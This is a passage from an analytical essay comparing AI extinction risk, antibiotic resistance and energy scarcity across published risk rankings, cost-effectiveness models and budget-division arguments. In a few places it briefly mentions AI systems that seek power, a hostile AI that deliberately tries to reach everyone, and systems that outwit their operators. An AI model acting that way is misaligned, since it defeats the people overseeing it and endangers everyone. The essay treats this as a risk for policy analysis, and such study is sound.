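Ord has explained his figure for AI as an even chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a one-in-five chance that humanity fails to survive the transition. His estimates allow for the precautions he expects people to take, and would be substantially higher without them. He warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. An error that large could put engineered pandemics first, but would not put nuclear war above AI.

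Ord's table has no row for antibiotic resistance. Its closest category to energy scarcity is "other environmental damage", which includes resource depletion. Ord presents the table as a guide to one kind of risk, so the omission of antibiotic resistance does not mean he considers the 39 million deaths the burden study forecasts by 2050 unimportant. He says that priorities also depend on how tractable and neglected each risk is.

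The same forecasters can rank threats differently depending on the outcome they are forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters judged nuclear war more likely than AI to cause a global catastrophe but less likely to cause extinction.

Ord returned to the subject in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but did not issue a new table. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the highest emissions paths now look unlikely, and that the risk from nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. His view of AI was more mixed. Systems trained on human writing seemed easier to him to give human values than the game-playing agents he had in mind in 2020, but companies had begun to race each other.

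80,000 Hours starts from similar ethical views but uses the priority formula to ask where one more person could do the most good. In 2025 it decided to focus on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence. It ranks AI systems that seek power first, and also ranks AI-assisted concentration of power and engineered pandemics highly. Neither antibiotic resistance nor energy scarcity is among its top problems. Global health and climate change rank lower, mainly because they pose less of a threat to humanity's whole future and already receive far more money.

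This list ranks problems by how much good one more worker could do, so it is a poor guide to dividing a national budget. If thousands of readers followed it into AI safety, the field would become less neglected and the advice would have to change. Someone who accepts Ord's probability estimates but thinks nobody can make advanced AI safe should reject the list's order.

### Surveying expert opinion

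The World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, bases its ranking on opinion instead of a model. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and charities rated the severity of 33 risks over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 to 7. The Forum then ranked the risks by average score.

"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th on the two-year list and fifth on the ten-year list, the largest rise of any risk. Economic conflict between countries led the two-year list, and extreme weather led the ten-year list. Infectious disease did not reach the top ten on either. The Forum's definition of infectious disease includes antimicrobial resistance, so respondents could not report worry about resistant bacteria separately from worry about a new pandemic. An energy shock could fall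 under supply chains, infrastructure or economic conflict, so it is hard to find in the results. The survey closed in September 2025, five months before the war that almost stopped tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz.

Averaging scores on a short scale hides disagreement about extreme outcomes. Suppose half the respondents think AI could kill everyone and give it a 7, the maximum, while the others expect a nuisance and give it a 2. AI then averages 4.5 and ranks below a risk that everybody scores at 5. A respondent who fears extinction can't give AI more than a 7, the same score another respondent might give a deep recession.

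The results also follow recent news. In January 2020, with Covid-19 already spreading in China, the Forum's report ranked infectious disease tenth by impact and left it out of the ten most likely risks. The survey is useful evidence of what influential people worry about, and so of what governments may soon discuss, but it is much weaker evidence of what will do the most harm.

### Planning for a country

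Governments compile lists of risks so that ministries and emergency services know what to prepare for. The 2025 edition of the UK's *National Risk Register* describes 89 sudden events. For each one, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario and score its likelihood and its impact on Britain from 1 to 5. They consider accidents and natural hazards over five years and deliberate attacks over two.

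The register suits energy shocks very well, with separate scenarios for a failure of the national electricity grid and a disruption of the world's oil trade routes. Antimicrobial resistance develops too slowly to fit, so the government covers it in a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025), along with long-term risks from AI. Neither appears on the register's grid. Energy scarcity, which is missing from the Lancet Commission's list, is therefore the easiest of the three problems to find in the register.

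The impact scale gives human extinction the same score as a severe pandemic. Its top score of 5 covers any event with about 1,000 deaths or more, and the register's pandemic scenario has up to 840,000. An emergency planner may not need a higher score, since hospitals and police will be overwhelmed in either case. But nobody could use the grid to decide how much more to spend on preventing extinction than on preventing a severe pandemic. The short period also excludes a danger that is unlikely in the next five years but would need ten years of preparation.

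*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which the US Congress required by law, looks further ahead. RAND, a US research institute, produced it for the Department of Homeland Security. It covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. Congress named nearly all of these in the law, and AI represents its wider category of emerging technologies. Antibiotic resistance and energy scarcity don't have their own chapters because Congress didn't ask for them.

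RAND assesses six threats without ranking them. It finds that the risks from pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI have grown or will probably grow in the coming decade, while those from asteroids and volcanoes have not. It describes AI largely as something that could make other disasters more likely, for example by helping someone design a pathogen, and regards the evidence as very uncertain. This reading is cautious, but it gives officials little help in deciding whether to prioritize AI or pandemics. An increase in a small risk may also matter less than a large risk that stays the same.

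The table compares where each list puts the three problems.

| List | What it measures | AI | Antibiotic resistance | Energy scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet Commission (2026) | Avoidable loss of healthy life by 2100 | Upper tier; 10.4 billion DALYs | Second tier; 1–13.8 billion DALYs | Absent; smoke deaths would fall under air pollution |
| Ord (2020) | Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years | First, at 1 in 10 | Absent | Part of other environmental damage, at 1 in 1,000 |
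| 80,000 Hours | Good done by one more person | First | Not among the top problems | Not among the top problems |
| World Economic Forum (2026) | Average opinion of severity | 30th over two years, fifth over ten | Part of infectious disease, outside the top ten | Split among several risks |
| UK register (2025) | Likelihood and impact of sudden events in Britain | Separate analysis, not on the grid | Separate analysis, not on the grid | Several scored scenarios |
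| RAND (2024) | Trends in six global catastrophic risks | Included; probably growing | No separate assessment | No separate assessment |

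## Comparing the three and dividing effort

The published lists disagree partly because each measures something different. If we use the same calculation for all three problems, any remaining disagreement comes from the figures we choose. The calculation here is only illustrative. Several inputs are guesses, and readers can replace any they don't believe.

### Deaths side by side

The simplest comparison counts expected deaths and ignores people who would never be born. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at roughly 0.4%, and experts put it at roughly 3%. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, those chances equal about 33 million and 246 million expected deaths. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* forecasts 39 million deaths attributable to resistance by 2050. On these figures, AI is either slightly less deadly than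 resistance or about six times as deadly.

The AI forecasts run to 2100 and the resistance forecast stops in 2050, so their totals are not directly comparable. For 2050, the superforecasters' median for AI is 0.03%, or 2.5 million expected deaths, and the experts' is 1.1%, or 90 million. Resistance would therefore cause 16 times as many expected deaths as AI by 2050 if the superforecasters are right, and less than half as many if the experts are. Dividing each total by its own number of years gives 440,000 to 3.3 million deaths a year for AI and 1.5 million for resistance, but the forecasters did not spread the danger from AI evenly over the century.

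The victims' ages also differ. Extinction would kill people of every age, who might lose 50 healthy years each on average. Someone who dies from antibiotic resistance loses about 30, and that number is falling as the victims get older. Many people alive today will have died of something else by 2080, so counting only them would reduce AI's total more than the total for resistance. The calculation below instead counts everyone alive when the harm happens, with the population fixed at 8.2 billion.

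The AI total leaves out disasters that some people would survive. Subtracting the extinction forecasts from the catastrophe forecasts suggests a further 1.75% chance (superforecasters) or 9% chance (experts) of an AI disaster that kills over a tenth of humanity but not everyone. That adds at least 14 million expected deaths using the superforecasters' figures, or 74 million using the experts'.

A total is also a poor guide to what money can prevent. New drugs might avert 11 million of the 39 million deaths from antibiotic resistance, but nobody knows the equivalent share for AI.

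The only usable figure for energy scarcity is the 3 million deaths a year from cooking and heating smoke, as there are no comparable figures for supply shocks or lack of electricity. Scarcity also carries an indirect risk, that it leads to a great-power war and the war leads to something worse. On the more plausible guesses, the chance of this is between one in 6,000 and one in 1,200 over a century. Even if every such catastrophe killed everyone, that would add only 14,000 to 68,000 expected deaths a year, at most about 2% of the toll from smoke. For anyone who counts only people alive now, energy scarcity is therefore almost entirely a present harm. The indirect risk matters mainly to people who give weight to future generations, and even they have no defensible estimate of how much spending an extra $1bn on energy security would reduce it.

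### Adding spending and tractability

To compare what extra money would do, we can use the logarithmic rule, under which each doubling of effort removes the same share of a problem:

healthy years saved = yearly harm × share removed by a doubling × number of doublings

For example, antibiotic resistance causes the loss of about 45 million healthy years of life annually. If current spending is $1.5bn a year, an extra $100m a year is 0.093 of a doubling. If a full doubling would prevent 10% of the loss, the extra money would prevent 0.93% of it, or about 420,000 lost years annually.

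In the table, a middle value follows each range. The middle case for AI uses a 1% chance of extinction by 2100.

| | AI extinction | Antibiotic resistance | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 0.44m–3.3m (1.1m) | 1.5m | 3m |
| Healthy years lost per death | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Spending a year | $330m–$1bn ($500m) | $1bn–$2bn ($1.5bn) | $2bn–$5bn ($3bn) |
| Share removed by doubling it | 0.1–10% (1%) | 5–20% (10%) | 1–20% (5%) |
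| Healthy years saved each year by an extra $100m a year, middle case | 140,000 | 420,000 | 210,000 |
| Same, worst to best | 3,000–6.3m | 160,000–1.2m | 26,000–1.3m |

Some evidence supports the share for resistance. The earlier estimate for new drugs was that $60bn would prevent 11.1 million deaths by 2050. An extra $2.3bn a year would therefore prevent 28% of the deaths, or about 21% per doubling. The middle value of 10% assumes that the drugs work half as well as estimated.

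The figures for smoke are weaker. The IEA estimates that another $4bn a year would give everyone clean cooking by 2040. If that prevented a tenth of the deaths from smoke, doubling a $3bn budget would prevent about 8%. But the $3bn is a guess, and the disappointing trial of gas stoves suggests the health benefits could be smaller.

There is no defensible estimate of how much AI risk each doubling of spending would remove. The experts in the 2025 Delphi study thought cost-effective precautions could cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities from 21.5% to 12%. Each doubling would remove about 13% of the original risk if that cut took ten times current spending, or about 4% if it took a thousand times. But the experts were judging disasters far smaller than extinction, and precautions that prevent those disasters might do little against a system that can outwit its operators.

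### What reverses the order

In the middle case, antibiotic resistance comes first, smoke second and AI last. Changing a single assumption can put any of the three first. The table shows how many healthy years, in thousands, the extra $100m would save each year.

| Change to the middle case | AI | Resistance | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 420 | 210 |
| The risk from AI is 0.4% | 58 | 420 | 210 |
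| The risk from AI is 3% | 430 | 420 | 210 |
| Doubling AI safety work removes 5% of the risk | 720 | 420 | 210 |
| All the AI risk falls in the next ten years | 1,080 | 420 | 210 |
| Four centuries of future people count | 1,150 | 420 | 210 |
| Doubling resistance spending removes 5% of the harm | 140 | 210 | 210 |
| Doubling clean-cooking spending removes 15% of the harm | 140 | 420 | 640 |

Antibiotic resistance ranks above AI if doubling safety work would remove less than about 2.9% of the risk from AI. This break-even point falls to about 1% if the chance of extinction is 3%, and rises to about 7% if the chance is 0.4%. All these values are well within the range that informed people consider possible, so either problem could rank above the other on this way of counting.

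The guesses about the tractability of AI risk differ by a factor of 100, while the two forecasts of disaster differ by a factor of 7.5. Evidence on whether safety research works would therefore help settle the ranking more than another survey of extinction estimates, although public argument about AI mostly concerns the probability of disaster. It could make sense to fund some AI safety work partly to get this evidence.

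The ten-year row has a large effect because, in the middle case, people pay for extra safety work for 75 years. If the danger arrives sooner and the same proportional increase in effort still removes 1% of it, they pay for far fewer years and save just as many people.

Delay can also change the ranking. If a funder waits five years to start, the loss in the middle case is 2.1 million healthy years for resistance and 1.1 million for smoke. For AI, the loss ranges from 0.7 million, if the danger is spread evenly over 75 years, to all 10.8 million, if the decisive system arrives during the delay. AI ranks last on the yearly figures, but it is the most urgent of the three if the chance of such an early arrival is above roughly one in five.

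### What AI safety might be worth in total

These figures concern the next $100m. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers the whole budget and counts only Americans now alive. Jones starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3%. In his main case, he assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Valuing each life at $10m, he finds that the country should spend 15.8% of its GDP on reducing the risk every year.

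He also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. According to Stanford GSB (2026), he concluded that spending should be at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310bn a year.

The calculation in Jones's main case seems wrong, however. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000 at Jones's figure of $56,000 a year. In the model, this lowers the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10m. Jones appears to compare the benefit with one year's spending, although the programme lasts ten years. If so, correcting this would reduce the best level of spending in his main case to zero.

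He may still be right that the present budget is far too small, because his model makes a very pessimistic assumption about the first few billion dollars, implying that an extra $1bn would remove only about 0.001% of the risk. If doubling a $500m safety budget for ten years, at a cost of $5bn, instead removed 1% of a 1% risk, it would save an expected 34,000 American lives at about $150,000 each, which is cheap by the standards of US safety policy. Worldwide, it would save an expected 820,000 lives at about $6,100 each, close to the $5,400 estimated for new antibiotics.

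*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that even at a 1% risk, society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid extinction. That is what safety would be worth if money could buy it, so a budget also has to reflect how much the spending would reduce the risk.

### Why the top problem need not get everything

Suppose doubling AI safety work would remove 5% of the risk from AI, which is enough to rank AI first. If a group of governments had an extra $2bn a year for AI and antibiotic resistance, giving all of it to AI would be a mistake, because the later dollars would reduce the risk much less than the early ones.

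| Division of $2bn a year | Saved through AI work | Saved through resistance work | Total healthy years saved each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to AI | 6.3m | 0 | 6.3m |
| Half to each | 4.3m | 3.3m | 7.6m |
| All to resistance | 0 | 5.5m | 5.5m |

The governments should divide the money so that the last dollar does equal good in both problems. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is proportional to harm × tractability ÷ spending. The best total budgets are therefore proportional to harm × tractability, which is 2.7 million for AI and 4.5 million for resistance. AI already receives $500m and resistance $1.5bn, which makes $4bn in total with the new money. Splitting that total in proportion gives about $1.5bn to AI and $2.5bn to resistance, an increase of about $1bn for each. Another $100m would then save about 260,000 healthy years in either field.

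The first $410m should all go to AI, so a donor with $10m has no reason to split her gift on these grounds. She can give it all to the problem where the next dollar does the most good and reassess when the budgets change.

Differences in skill are another reason to divide effort among the three risks. If AI work were worth three times as much as work on antibiotic resistance for someone equally good at both, a microbiologist who was a tenth as good at AI work as at her own would achieve only 30% as much by switching to AI. For the same reason, a country with many microbiologists should expect to do more on resistant infections than a worldwide ranking suggests.

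Uncertainty about values is harder to handle. Someone might think it equally plausible that future people count and that they don't. If she averages the two results for AI, 1.15 million and 140,000, she gets about 650,000 and puts AI first. The view with the larger numbers tends to dominate such averages, even if she thinks it unlikely. She could instead divide the budget between the views according to their plausibility, and spend each share on whatever is best under that view. Holden Karnofsky defended a version of this, called "worldview diversification", at Open Philanthropy. It keeps the whole budget from going to one speculative view, but the resulting split looks wasteful on either view alone.

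Some measures help with several problems at once. A laboratory that sequences microbes from patients and sewage can track resistance genes and also detect a new epidemic, including one caused by a microbe engineered with the help of AI. Suppose $100m spent on such laboratories saves 300,000 healthy years from resistance and 200,000 from epidemics, while the same sum spent on new drugs saves 420,000 from resistance. A funder who looks only at resistance will choose the drugs, although the laboratories save 500,000 years in total. Reliable electricity for clinics also helps with energy poverty and resistance.

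ÓhÉigeartaigh argues more broadly that a civilisation that deals well with pandemics and environmental damage will have more resources, foresight and ability to cooperate when it faces a threat of extinction. This is plausible, but as with risk factors, somebody has to estimate the size of the effect.

Measures that help against several risks can also conflict. *No Place to Hide?* reviews which places could best withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks and pandemics. Isolation, home-grown food, good government and decentralised systems often help, but many of these can undermine each other. For example, an island that closes its ports to keep out a virus may run short of imported fuel and medicine. Australia appears resilient to the widest range of disasters, but it would still need trade.

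### Prevention, response and resilience

Effort also has to be divided within a single risk. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of protection. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and recover. If *c*, *g* and *e* are the chances that a threat gets past each layer once it has passed the ones before, the chance of extinction is:

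*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Halving any of the three probabilities also halves *p*, the chance of extinction, so the best layer to strengthen is the one where a given sum can halve the chance of failure the most times. Suppose an engineered disease has a 20% chance of starting an outbreak, a 10% chance of then becoming a global catastrophe, and a 1% chance of then killing everyone. The chance of extinction is one in 5,000. A funder could reduce the chance of an outbreak from 20% to 10%, or spend the same money on refuges that cut the final chance from 1% to 0.25%. The refuges would cut the risk of extinction to a quarter, while reducing the chance of an outbreak would only halve it, even though that reduction is much larger in percentage points.

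Sometimes one layer of defence can do very little. Once a large asteroid has struck, hardly anything can keep the damage from becoming global, so Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food instead. They class a hostile AI as an "agency" risk, meaning that it would deliberately try to reach everybody. Refuges would probably protect people less from it than from a virus, so a larger share of the AI budget should go to prevention.

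Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend funding all three layers if the budget is large and each layer has a reasonable chance of working, again because of diminishing returns. A small budget may run out before a second layer is worth funding. They do not address how to divide money between risks, and they leave out interactions between layers, such as travel restrictions that slow an epidemic but delay research on a cure.

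Energy scarcity could matter without being able to kill everyone, because an energy crisis might weaken the layers of defence against other threats. Similarly, the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes, happened after an attack on another airport diverted traffic, which blocked the usual taxi routes. If an energy crisis made each of the three layers 10% more likely to fail, the chance of extinction would rise by about a third (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it an open question whether it is better to work on such risk factors or on particular threats.

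### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns

Dividing effort is harder if attention to one problem takes attention from the rest. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues name the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among those who argue that talk of extinction distracts from current problems. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

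Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's possible effects.

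The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such fall in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

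This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about priorities, because Hoes and Gilardi did not measure budgets. Participants could rate every danger highly, while a minister with a fixed budget has to choose among them. Participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, and years of news coverage might affect them differently. Hoes and Gilardi list the importance of other societal issues among their outcomes but report no result for it in the main text, so we can't tell from their findings whether fear of AI reduces concern about resistant infections or energy.

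Warnings of extinction may not hold people's attention long enough to displace much concern about other risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that concern about AI rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health.

Time that specialists spend on one risk, however, can't be spent on another. Jehn and colleagues found that in 2020 new publications on pandemics increased, while those in every other cluster of catastrophic-risk research fell or stayed the same. Research in the life sciences shifted towards Covid-19 in a similar way. Researchers were probably right to move during an emergency, but other work suffered. AI safety could likewise draw talented people away from biology, though it mostly recruits people trained in computing and mathematics.

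Money for AI safety does not have to come from other good causes. The British government ended the Fleming Fund, which supported laboratories working on antibiotic resistance, amid aid cuts meant to pay for defence, not AI research. Jones raises the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety work. A 0.1% levy on the $725bn that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026 would raise $725m, enough to more than double a $500m safety budget.
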